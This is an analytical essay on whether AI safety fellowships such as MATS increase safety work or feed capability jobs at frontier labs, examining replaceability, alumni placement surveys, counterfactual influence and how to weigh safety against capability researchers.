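If a lab can fill a job without MATS, it matters less whether a MATS alumnus takes the job. Some people therefore expect training programs to have little influence. On this view, alumni on safety teams do little good and alumni on product teams do little harm, because the labs would have done much the same without them.

### The next candidate

If a former fellow turns down a job at a lab and the lab hires the next person on its list, the lab's work changes only by the difference between what the two would have done there. That difference is close to zero if they are equally able and have the same aims.

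80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) illustrates the argument with a surgeon who seems to save 100 lives by performing 100 operations. If that surgeon hadn't taken the job, another probably would have, and would have saved many of the same patients. In its early days 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and it used this as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs. By 2015 it regretted this and apologized, fearing that it had put people off working for effective organizations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

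Its main correction was that replaceability makes a person's true effect smaller than it looks, but nobody knows how much smaller. Work that appears to do great harm would still do great harm if its true effect were half as large. 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

If a particular person hadn't applied, a lab might have left the post empty. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, economists study this as the elasticity of labor, which here means how much employment rises when one more qualified person applies. Employment doesn't rise at a lab with a fixed number of posts, but it rises by one at a lab that hires everyone above a certain standard.

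Most employers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the fellow would do work worth 100 units a year and the next candidate 90. If the lab would certainly have hired the next candidate otherwise, the fellow adds 10 units. If the lab had a 30% chance of hiring nobody otherwise, the fellow adds 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37 units. That is more than a third of the fellow's work, even though the two candidates are almost equally good.

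Frontier labs do seem to be short of people. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) treats their high salaries and fast hiring as evidence of this, and recent figures also suggest a shortage. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) put Anthropic's personnel costs at about $322,000 per employee in one quarter. But nearly two thirds of that was stock, so the figure partly reflects the company's rapidly rising value. Averages are also weak evidence about the junior jobs that many recent fellows would apply for.

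The labs' leaders disagree about how much better the best candidates are than the next best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refused to compete on those terms. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, he saw no reason to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had picked them. Amodei has an interest in keeping pay down, but if he is right that such colleagues are equally skilled, labs could replace even many of their most sought-after staff without losing much.

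A safety-minded candidate may also differ from the next one in aims. Two engineers could write equally good code, but only one might object to a rushed release. In a capability job, a more skilled engineer speeds up the lab's work, but one who worries more about safety may make it more careful. Knowing that a fellow is a better engineer than the next candidate therefore doesn't tell us whether hiring the fellow makes things better or worse.

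Labs can narrow the difference in aims between former fellows and other hires by screening everyone for the same attitudes. Anthropic reportedly asks applicants how they would react if it abandoned AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate, quoted in *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026), admitted that he would not be happy about it. If most finalists give better answers than his, a former fellow who is hired may be no more concerned about safety than the runner-up. The difference is probably larger at labs or on teams that don't screen for this.

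The candidate who isn't hired also goes on to do other work. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who takes a job from an equally suitable candidate may mostly advance the displaced candidate's priorities. If one safety researcher beats another to a job at METR, the other may find safety work elsewhere, and the field keeps both. If a safety researcher instead takes a product job at a lab, the engineer they displaced may join a rival's product team. The safety field then loses a researcher and the rival gains an engineer, while the lab gains almost nothing.

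80,000 Hours has since revised its 2023 review, and Arden Koehler (2024) wrote in the announcement that events in the intervening year had made it more concerned about people working at frontier companies. In the revised review, 80,000 Hours still recommends some of these jobs, but it rejects the excuse that harmful work makes no difference because someone else would do it. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. It thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

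### A hundred people among thousands

Former fellows might be too few to matter, even if nobody could replace them. Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through research fellowships in 2026. If 4.5% of them took lab jobs outside safety, a rate estimated from alumni records, that would be about 90 to 113 people.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which technical staff made up 56% of the company. The two figures may be from slightly different dates, but together they suggest about 2,970 technical employees.

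OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026). Assuming 56% of them were also technical, that would be about 2,520 technical employees in March and 4,480 in December.

| | All staff | Technical staff at 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | about 2,970 |
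| OpenAI, March 2026 | about 4,500 | about 2,520 |
| OpenAI, planned for end of 2026 | about 8,000 | about 4,480 |

A year's 90 to 113 alumni would then equal 1.2% to 2.1% of the two labs' technical staff. Google DeepMind is left out for lack of a comparable figure, and including it would lower the percentage. This calculation illustrates scale and does not estimate how many fellows the labs hired. Anthropic grew by roughly 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the whole group would amount to about two weeks of its growth.

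Adding 2% to a lab's technical staff probably wouldn't make it 2% faster. Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and extra researchers have to share the same chips.

An anonymous expert made a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects 11 answers to whether people worried about AI should take capability jobs. The expert compared one more capability researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. One person would add 1/6,000 to the total and might learn a great deal that was useful for safety. But the expert warned that the argument did not apply to big actors such as labs and funders. A funder that pays for most of the fellowships influences hundreds of careers a year, so it can't assume its effect is as small as one person's.

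The comparison also assumes that everyone contributes about the same amount. A hundred people spread across a lab's products would matter less than ten who found a much cheaper way to train its models.

The scale argument is weaker for safety work than for capability work, because the safety field has only a few thousand researchers. The same hundred people would be 5% of a field of 2,000 and about 3% of a field of 3,000. A program that sends equal numbers into each kind of work therefore enlarges the safety field by a greater proportion. How much good this does depends on whether the extra safety researchers can influence what the labs do.

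### Incentives and the people in charge

A company's incentives can limit what its staff achieve, no matter how many of them worry about AI. A manager who delays a model by six months may lose customers to a rival, and a more cautious successor would face the same choice. 80,000 Hours points out that the leading companies all face huge commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and expects this to make them behave more alike, even though some take the risks more seriously than others.

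Incentives can also change what employees want. An anonymous expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours would not have been surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there and came to think the risks were exaggerated, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Money may have a similar effect. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *Mỹ* (2026) that after Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November 2026, about 96% of its employees held stock worth more than $1 million. Someone with that much to lose may find it harder to argue for a pause, although they can also better afford to resign.

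But a few people have far more influence than the rest. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it on ordinary issues, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). All seven used to work at OpenAI. They left in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and started what became one of its main competitors. It therefore mattered which seven people OpenAI had hired, whether or not their leaving made AI safer.

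Even Anthropic's founders don't claim to be free of competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also noted the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. The prospectus may understate how much Anthropic's leaders would sacrifice for safety, because a company has reason to reassure investors that it will keep up. Still, if the people with the most votes feel unable to slow down unless rivals do, a new researcher on a safety team can hardly make the company slow down.

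In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to fire its CEO, Sam Altman. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and he soon regained control and replaced the board. Together, the employees had more power than the few people with the legal right to decide. An individual hire may therefore matter little alone but still help determine which side a large group takes.

The typical alumnus of a training program could therefore be a poor guide to the program's total effect. Suppose one alumnus in 500 eventually decides whether a lab releases a dangerous model. A survey of the other 499 might show almost no effect and miss most of what the program achieved. The anonymous expert who warned about changing views favored taking a capability job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. Most fellows won't start in such a job, so a program that relies on this route has to wait years to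 find out whether it worked.

### When AI does the research

Some of those years may come too late. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But other evidence suggests that Claude does much of the work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic also uses Claude to run experiments, process training data and automate safety audits, all tasks that might once have helped train new safety researchers.

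This has already affected whom Anthropic hires. In the study that Financial Express describes, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) points out that the company tripled in size in a year, so a hiring freeze does not explain the fall. If technical hiring also tripled, Anthropic would have hired about as many juniors as before. Even so, a fellowship can no longer expect junior jobs to grow as fast as the labs do.

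The commenter on Bergal's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who guessed that half of newcomers would never catch up with AI in research also said that they would already give less priority to the earliest stages of training. Someone who knows too little about AI safety might get a job managing AI agents and then lose it to another agent. This weakens the case for introductory courses and programs for school students more than the case for a fellowship for experienced engineers.

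One person replied that even some high school students have done useful work within a year, and another pointed out that able recruits use AI to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge. The first commenter also conceded that the argument applied much less to work outside research, such as policy and communications. AI can draft a briefing for a minister, but the minister may still want to question a person whose judgment they trust.

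Automation could even make individual hires matter more. In Anthropic's research teams, AI agents worked 19 hours for every hour that a person worked. Agents can now do far more useful work when a researcher chooses a good question, and waste far more effort when the researcher chooses a bad one. Other candidates for the job would have the same agents, so the difference between candidates would depend less on who writes better code and more on who chooses better problems. Anthropic's hiring managers seem to agree. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* (2026) quotes the company's finding that they increasingly look for "judgment and commitment". Five weeks of coding exercises may be a poor way to develop either. A research project with a good mentor seems more promising, though it is slower and much harder to offer to thousands of people.

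AI safety may soon lack people more than money. One commenter on Bergal's post expected Anthropic's newly rich staff to give much more to the field, which would leave it short of people and projects worth funding. Some of the money could pay for AI agents instead of human researchers, but someone would still have to decide what the agents should study and whether to believe their results. Training people to do this takes time, so a funder that waits for the money to arrive before starting will face a further delay.

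## Where alumni work

The balance between safety work and capability work depends partly on how many alumni take each kind of job. MATS has published more about this than most programs, but estimates of the share of its alumni in capability jobs range from 1.4% to about 10%.

### What 72 alumni told MATS

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are wrong). Another 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on AI capabilities. About a fifth did something else, such as academic research on other subjects.

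Thirty-five respondents had alignment jobs, 21 worked independently and one did capability work. MATS's figure of 78% working on alignment includes both of the first two groups, so more than a third of the people it counts had no employer in the field. Independent researchers often depend on short grants. One respondent had found these too stressful and had spent years applying for safety jobs that fit their circumstances.

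The 1.4% figure was originally 7%. MATS had listed five alumni in capability work, then removed two who were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the program before winter 2023–24. That left three, including the one on Anthropic's pretraining team. Two of the three first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind MATS's statistics, which left one person out of 72.

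Adding the two late answers from alumni in capability jobs would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers this misleading because several other alumni also answered late, so adding only those two would inflate the share in capability jobs. That objection is fair, but MATS could have added all the late answers. One more person in capability work among the 72 would have doubled the published share.

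The people who never answered matter more. If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 of them are missing from the results. The true capability share is lowest if none of the 85 did capability work and highest if all of them did:

- Lowest: 1 ÷ 157 = 0.6%
- Highest: (1 + 85) ÷ 157 = 55%

The two late answers raise the lower limit to 3 out of 157, or 1.9%. By the same method, the share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

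Response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, probably lowers the published share of alumni in capability jobs. Someone on a product team may see little point in filling in a form for a safety program, or may not want to tell the program where they ended up. There is no reason to think that all 85 missing alumni took capability jobs, but if 10% did, the share for all 157 would be about 6%, and if 20% did, it would be about 11%.

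The survey doesn't give the number of alumni at frontier labs either. When a reader asked for it, MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen alignment and control as their category, and some had also chosen capabilities. It added that it was looking up each person's employer separately, since most of that information was public.

### Public profiles

Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships rather than relying on them to respond. When a reader asked how many worked for frontier labs, he roughly estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team.

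Clay warned that he had produced his figures very quickly. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged subjectively whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He thought the results were probably about right but wanted readers to treat them as a rough indication. One reader was surprised that so many fellows seemed to work in safety. Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships did as well as MATS, but said his overall proportion was very similar to the one MATS had found.

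The share of alumni who do capability work could be higher or lower than his 4.5%. A lab employee outside the safety teams may work in security, policy or recruitment and do nothing to make the models stronger. Someone who trains models at a smaller company does capability work but wouldn't be counted in the estimate. Profiles also go out of date, and many don't name a person's team.

The average also covers very different programs. MATS supplied 218 of the profiles, GovAI 118, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, 21. Policy researchers and journalists rarely have the skills to train a frontier model, so the roughly 30 people at labs probably came disproportionately from MATS and the other technical programs. If all of them came from MATS, they would be about 13% of its alumni in the data. Clay gave no breakdown by program, but the rate for MATS is probably well above 4.5%.

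Some fellows go on to another fellowship, including 17 of 84 alumni at ERA, 12 of 62 at Talos, and 10 of 67 at Pivotal, a research fellowship in London. The proportion was lower at the more senior programs, with 12 of 118 at GovAI and 15 of 218 at MATS. A survey taken during a second fellowship could count it as a safety job, although the fellow may still be looking for a permanent one.

Clay's records also include some people from programs outside the nine. Counting moves in either direction, thirteen people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Adding up the programs' placement figures would therefore count some people twice. SPAR trains far more people than these counts cover, so they can't show where its typical participant goes.

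### How many reach the labs

Many fellows who wanted jobs at frontier labs in 2024 did not get them, contrary to what critics who call the fellowships a supply line for those labs would expect. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied that spring for a four-month extension to finish their research. It surveyed or interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended.

Of the 18, 61% worked full time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. A third did independent research, and 22% were studying for doctorates. Three had no paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of how it prepared fellows to leave.

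Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Several had tried, and at least one was unemployed. One person joined a lab, but in a technical job outside safety.

In an earlier survey, most of the 16 fellows who replied worried that they had too little technical experience, and they mentioned that top labs asked for three to five years in software or machine learning engineering. They also worried about how few safety jobs there were. Some needed visas to work in the United States, where most of those jobs are. The destinations they could choose from in the survey included technical roles in capabilities as well as safety jobs, so at least some may have been willing to take either.

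The sample is too small to support a firm rate. One person out of 18 is 6%, close to Clay's 4.5%, but if all 18 of the missing fellows had taken similar jobs, the true share would be 53%. MATS could also compare plans with results only for fellows who had reported both. Five months is a short time to change careers, and Anthropic has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so fellows who failed to get in then may have succeeded later. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a place at MATS automatically led to a lab job, at least in 2024.

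Anthropic's fellowship, which is also a recruiting program, has a much higher rate, with over 35% of past fellows joining the company's safety work full time. That figure excludes fellows who joined other kinds of teams at Anthropic or went to other labs, so the share who ended up at a frontier lab is probably higher. The company has given no comparable figure for fellows who moved into capability work.

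A later survey seems to show that most MATS alumni work at labs, but the analysis is unreliable. MATS received 123 answers in the third quarter of 2025, and an unsigned analysis covers 106 of them. According to its text, 50% to 80% or more of each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but its table gives 83% to 100%. Multiplying the table's percentages by the size of each cohort gives about 101 people at safety organizations and about 86 at frontier labs. Since there were only 106 people, at least about 81 must belong to both groups.

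That could happen if respondents could tick several kinds of employer, or if the analysis classed Anthropic and the other labs as safety organizations. But the lab figures are hard to believe for another reason. Thirty-three respondents had most recently taken part in the summer 2025 program or its extension. They had just finished or were still taking part, yet the analysis lists 31 of them as working at a frontier lab. Perhaps some fellows had a mentor at a lab and the analysis counted the mentor's employer as theirs.

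The analysis counted blank answers as "no", so missing answers can't explain the high figures. Its text ranks connections and a stronger résumé first among the benefits alumni credit to MATS, while its table ranks better skills first. The analysis acknowledges that successful alumni were more likely to take part. It gives no separate figure for capability work, so even a correct count of lab employees wouldn't answer the main question.

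### Eight to one

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used the 2024 survey to estimate that MATS sent three people into capability jobs for every hundred it sent into safety jobs. In 2026, another commenter replied that the ratio of safety to capability jobs was 8 to 1 in "longitudinal MATS career data", or 12 to 13 capability jobs for every hundred in safety. The second commenter referred to "our alumni", which suggests that they work at MATS.

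Longitudinal data follow the same people over time, so they can include those who ignored a survey and those who changed jobs after answering one. But the commenter gave no headcount or date and didn't define safety work or capability work. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS tells applicants, a ratio of 8 to 1 between the two means about 10% do capability work and 10% do something else.

By contrast, the 2024 survey had 56 people in alignment for the one in capabilities. Several differences between the two counts could account for the gap:

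| Change to the 2024 survey count | Safety | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
| Leave out independent researchers | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| Also add the two late answers | 35 | 3 | about 12 to 1 |

Leaving out independent researchers makes sense because the 8 to 1 figure was for alumni employed in each kind of job. Adding only the two late answers is less fair, for the reason MATS gave. But together the two changes bring the survey's ratio most of the way to 8 to 1 without assuming anybody changed jobs.

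Non-response alone could also explain the gap. Suppose that, of the 85 alumni who didn't answer, 51 worked in safety, 12 worked on capabilities and the rest did neither. Adding the respondents, 56 in safety and one in capabilities, would bring the totals to 107 and 13, or about 8 to 1. In that case, 60% of the non-respondents would have worked in safety, a smaller share than among the respondents.

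Some of the change may be real. The survey found 21 independent researchers, many of whom presumably had to find steadier work later. Labs have hired much faster since 2024, and the newer data presumably cover later cohorts. Without the underlying records, nobody outside MATS can tell how much of the difference comes from new jobs rather than better counting.

Even so, the 8 to 1 ratio is probably more accurate for MATS than 56 to 1. It appears to come from records of alumni careers rather than volunteers, and a MATS staff member would have had little reason to make the program look worse than it is. A capability share of around 10% would also fit Clay's data if most of the lab employees he found had been through MATS.

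The same rate may not hold for other programs. If it did, 200 to 250 of the people expected to go through research fellowships in 2026 would end up in capability work, about twice as many as Clay's rate implies.

Whether 8 to 1 is a good result depends on how much harm a capability researcher does. The commenter thought one new safety researcher of median ability could offset about a hundred new capability researchers, though ten was also a reasonable guess. By either estimate, MATS does far more good than harm. It would still do net good if one capability researcher did as much harm as seven safety researchers did good, but net harm if one did as much harm as ten did good, assuming that all of these people owed their jobs to the program.

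### Figures for applicants and donors

Programs give their highest placement figures when recruiting. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted 446 fellows so far and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A later MATS notice gave the same 80% figure only for alumni who had graduated before 2025, and added that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

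MATS also reports that 75% of everyone who graduated before 2026 works in alignment, transparency or security. If MATS used the same definition of safety work for both figures, fewer than 75% of the 2025 graduates work in safety, because including them lowers the average from 80%. Many of them may still be looking for a job. The figures could also differ because MATS defined safety work differently each time.

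LASR Labs, a London research program that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It doesn't say how it got this figure or how many alumni it counted. With cohorts that small, two or three people can change the percentage a lot. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who spent six months in safety and then joined a product team.

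BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached work full-time in safety. Both numbers could be right, because some people start a course and don't graduate, and an impactful role need not be in AI safety. A donor would learn very little about which program worked better by comparing BlueDot's 25% with the 90% from LASR Labs, because BlueDot runs online courses for thousands of people, while LASR Labs picks a handful who are already close to being researchers.

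The table lists these counts with the others. "Not given" means the program or researcher did not state that figure with the others in its row.

| Program | Date | Sample | Safety share | Capability share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78%, of whom over a third worked independently | 1.4% | Voluntary survey |
| MATS extension | late 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | 61% full time | 6% (one person, at a lab outside safety) | Survey and interviews |
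| Nine fellowships, Clay | undated | 647 alumni | similar to MATS | 4.5% at labs outside safety teams | Public profiles, judged quickly |
| MATS, cohorts from 4.0 on | 2025 | 106 alumni | 50% to over 80% in the text, 95% from the table | not given | Unsigned analysis of a voluntary survey |
| MATS, career data | 2026 | not given | 8 for every 1 in capabilities | about 10% if 80% work in safety | Comment by apparent staff member |
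| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 2026 | not given | 80% | not given | Recruitment notice |
| LASR Labs | undated | not given | 90% | not given | Recruitment posts |
| Anthropic Fellows | 2026 | past cohorts | over 35%, at Anthropic alone | not given | Company statement |

The safety shares in the table are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts only people it hired, MATS's survey includes people without an employer, and LASR Labs may include people who have since left the field. Few of the programs publish the share of alumni who work on capabilities, so when a program reports 80% in safety, the other 20% could be professors, job seekers or engineers training frontier models.

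### What a job title leaves out

Respondents to the 2024 survey classified their own work, and two with similar-sounding jobs chose different categories. The respondent at the startup incubator, who worked on safety companies, chose "AI capabilities", while another, who was co-founding a for-profit AI safety company with a product, did not. Someone else reading both descriptions might well have put them in the same category. The capability group had only three people, so one such choice changes its size by a third.

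A survey also records only what people are doing when they answer it. One respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's Anthropic team, which trains models to have dangerous traits so that researchers can study them. The survey would have recorded this person as a student, although a month or two later they would have been a safety researcher at a frontier lab. Moves out of safety work are harder to spot, because someone who leaves a lab's safety team for its pretraining team can keep the same title and employer.

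Among the extension fellows, 22% did some safety-related work, but not full time. Clay had to classify each such person as either working in AI safety or not. Someone who spends one day a week on safety tests and four on making a model faster could be classified either way.

Even a perfect record of everyone's daily tasks wouldn't settle what counts as safety work. One of Bergal's commenters wanted to count alignment research as capability work if it helps only with today's models. At a ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capability job, reclassifying 44% of the safety jobs would make the two groups equal.

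## What alumni would have done without the training

If a program admitted only people who were certain to do safety research anyway, all of its alumni would work in safety, but the program would deserve no credit for that. Counting where alumni work would give the same result for a program that recruited all of its alumni from banking and moved them into safety.

Real programs fall in between, but they choose people for traits that predict a career in the field. MATS looks for strong concern about the risks of AI and favors people who have already started in the field. In practice, applicants need some tangible research to get in, as MATS director Ryan Kidd discussed in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

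Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) points to another sign of selection. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it picks people and reporting the result as the effect of its training. But some of these alumni may have been willing to work unpaid for ten weeks because they had no other way to find a mentor.

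MATS asked the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done that winter instead. They could give several answers, and 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, while 21% said they might have taken a job outside alignment at a technology company. The question covered only that winter, so a fellow who would have spent it at a technology company might still have joined a safety team a year later.

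Kidd says that MATS aims more to speed people up than to convert them. He thinks it should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He adds that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who can't find anything better. This supports his claim that the alternatives are poor. It also means that if a given fellow hadn't come, someone nearly as good would have taken the place.

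Selection also complicates MATS's answer to the charge that it supplies people for capability work. In 2023 Kidd argued that most fellows would have worked in AI even without the program. MATS deserves a lot of credit if it drew them away from capability work, but it changed much less if they would have done safety work anyway. The more carefully MATS selects for concern about risk, the more likely it is that its fellows would have chosen safety work without it.

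### What 329 people named as their main influences

The largest published survey on this question comes from Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the programs. Bergal explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff of technical and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. They named the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. There was no list to choose from, and some gave answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

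In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. Her team sorted the answers into categories, a process she calls somewhat subjective.

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
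| Redwood | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

Bergal points out several biases. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organizations, which may have suggested people they had helped. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. The team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the published percentages appear to be uncorrected.

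Even a corrected sample would leave out everyone who tried the same programs and went into other fields. Someone who joined a university group, lost interest and became a doctor had no reason to be in the survey. The 82 people who named university groups might have come from groups with 1,000 members in total or 10,000, and a funder would judge the groups very differently depending on which it was.

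This also makes it hard to judge how much it means that six people named MATS. MATS had trained few people by the end of 2022, and only some of them can have been among the 329 respondents. Six would be an impressive number if ten respondents had attended, but a poor one if 60 had.

Most people also come to MATS after they have chosen the field. When Bergal asked Kidd to rank his own influences by importance, he put his university's effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last of seven. Yet he also said that the research phase had started his career. Both could be true if he got his aim from the group and MATS later helped him pursue it.

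A list of someone's top four influences can hide whether their career required all four, so that removing any one would have changed it, or whether any one would have been enough, so that removing a single program would have changed nothing. Kaufman, who works at Redwood, told Bergal that his internship there had been necessary for his job. He thought a conversation with Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat had probably been necessary too. Nadeau described the workshop that led to his start at Redwood as "extremely random". Accidents like these are evidence that a small event can change a career, but some other accident might have done the same a few months later.

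### What MATS alumni credit to the program

MATS reported that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But only 68% of the 72 respondents, or 49 people, had published alignment research during or since MATS. If the 78% refers to those 49, it represents about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

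The figure also combines two quite different answers. Someone who thinks a paper would possibly not have happened may still believe it probably would have. The papers also varied in kind, and the most common was a LessWrong post, which takes less work to publish than a conference paper.

Alumni claimed smaller effects on speed and quality. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made their publication much better.

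MATS also asked people who had got past the first round of a job application how the program had helped them. Of these, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them a credential that employers could recognize, and 8% said it had made no difference.

Some benefits of the training help the fellow more than they help the field. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people said the program had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had received a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A reference may only help one good candidate beat another, although it also saves the employer some work in assessing candidates. The analysis of these answers treats them as an upper limit on MATS's effect, since satisfied and successful alumni were the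 most likely to reply.

The 2024 survey asked about negative effects, which even satisfied people can report. One machine learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another respondent said MATS had made them feel they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement. A third wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. This is one of the survey's clearest claims that MATS changed someone's career.

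All of these alumni were guessing what they would have done without the training. A fellow who wrote a first paper at MATS knows how much the mentor helped, but not how many rejected applicants wrote a first paper that year without a mentor.

### Weighing safety jobs against capability jobs

Even if we knew exactly what alumni would have done, we would still need a way to compare a gain in safety work with a gain in capability work. In 2023, MATS guessed that one more median fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capability researchers. The commenter behind the 8 to 1 ratio later put the number at about 100, or perhaps 10.

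MATS gave two reasons for its estimate in 2023, but no measurements to support either. It thought most capability researchers did pointless work, such as generating images, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve.

The alumni who worry critics are not typical capability researchers, so the first reason may not apply to them even if it is true of the median researcher. A former fellow on a frontier lab's pretraining team works on some of the most capable models in the world. If that person speeds up the lab as much as ten median researchers would, a rate of 10 to 1 becomes 1 to 1.

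A simple model makes the second reason more precise. Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce produces the same amount of extra progress, so that adding one person makes less difference in a larger field. Suppose also that doubling the safety field would do as much good as doubling the capability field would do harm. With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, one new safety researcher would offset ten new capability researchers.

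On the same assumptions, a rate of 100 is hard to reach. With 2,000 to 3,000 safety researchers, either there would have to be 200,000 to 300,000 capability researchers, or doubling the safety field would have to do far more good than doubling the capability field does harm. The safety field has grown since 2023, which by itself should have lowered the rate, but the commenter raised it at least tenfold without giving a reason.

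Any fixed rate also assumes that enough safety research can make up for faster progress in AI, which may be false. A few dozen capability researchers could build a dangerous system before thousands of safety researchers work out how to control it.

The rates are best treated as guesses by people who know the field well but also run, or seem to work for, the program they are judging. The case for or against a program may not depend much on which rate is right.

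### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a program has 100 alumni, of whom 80 do safety work, including 30 at frontier labs, and 10 do capability work. The table gives two invented versions of what they would have done without the program. In case A, the program draws many of them away from capability work. In case B, most would have gone into safety anyway, and the program increases the number doing capability work.

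| | With the program | Without it, case A | Without it, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work at frontier labs | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety work elsewhere | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Capability work | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 25 | 33 |

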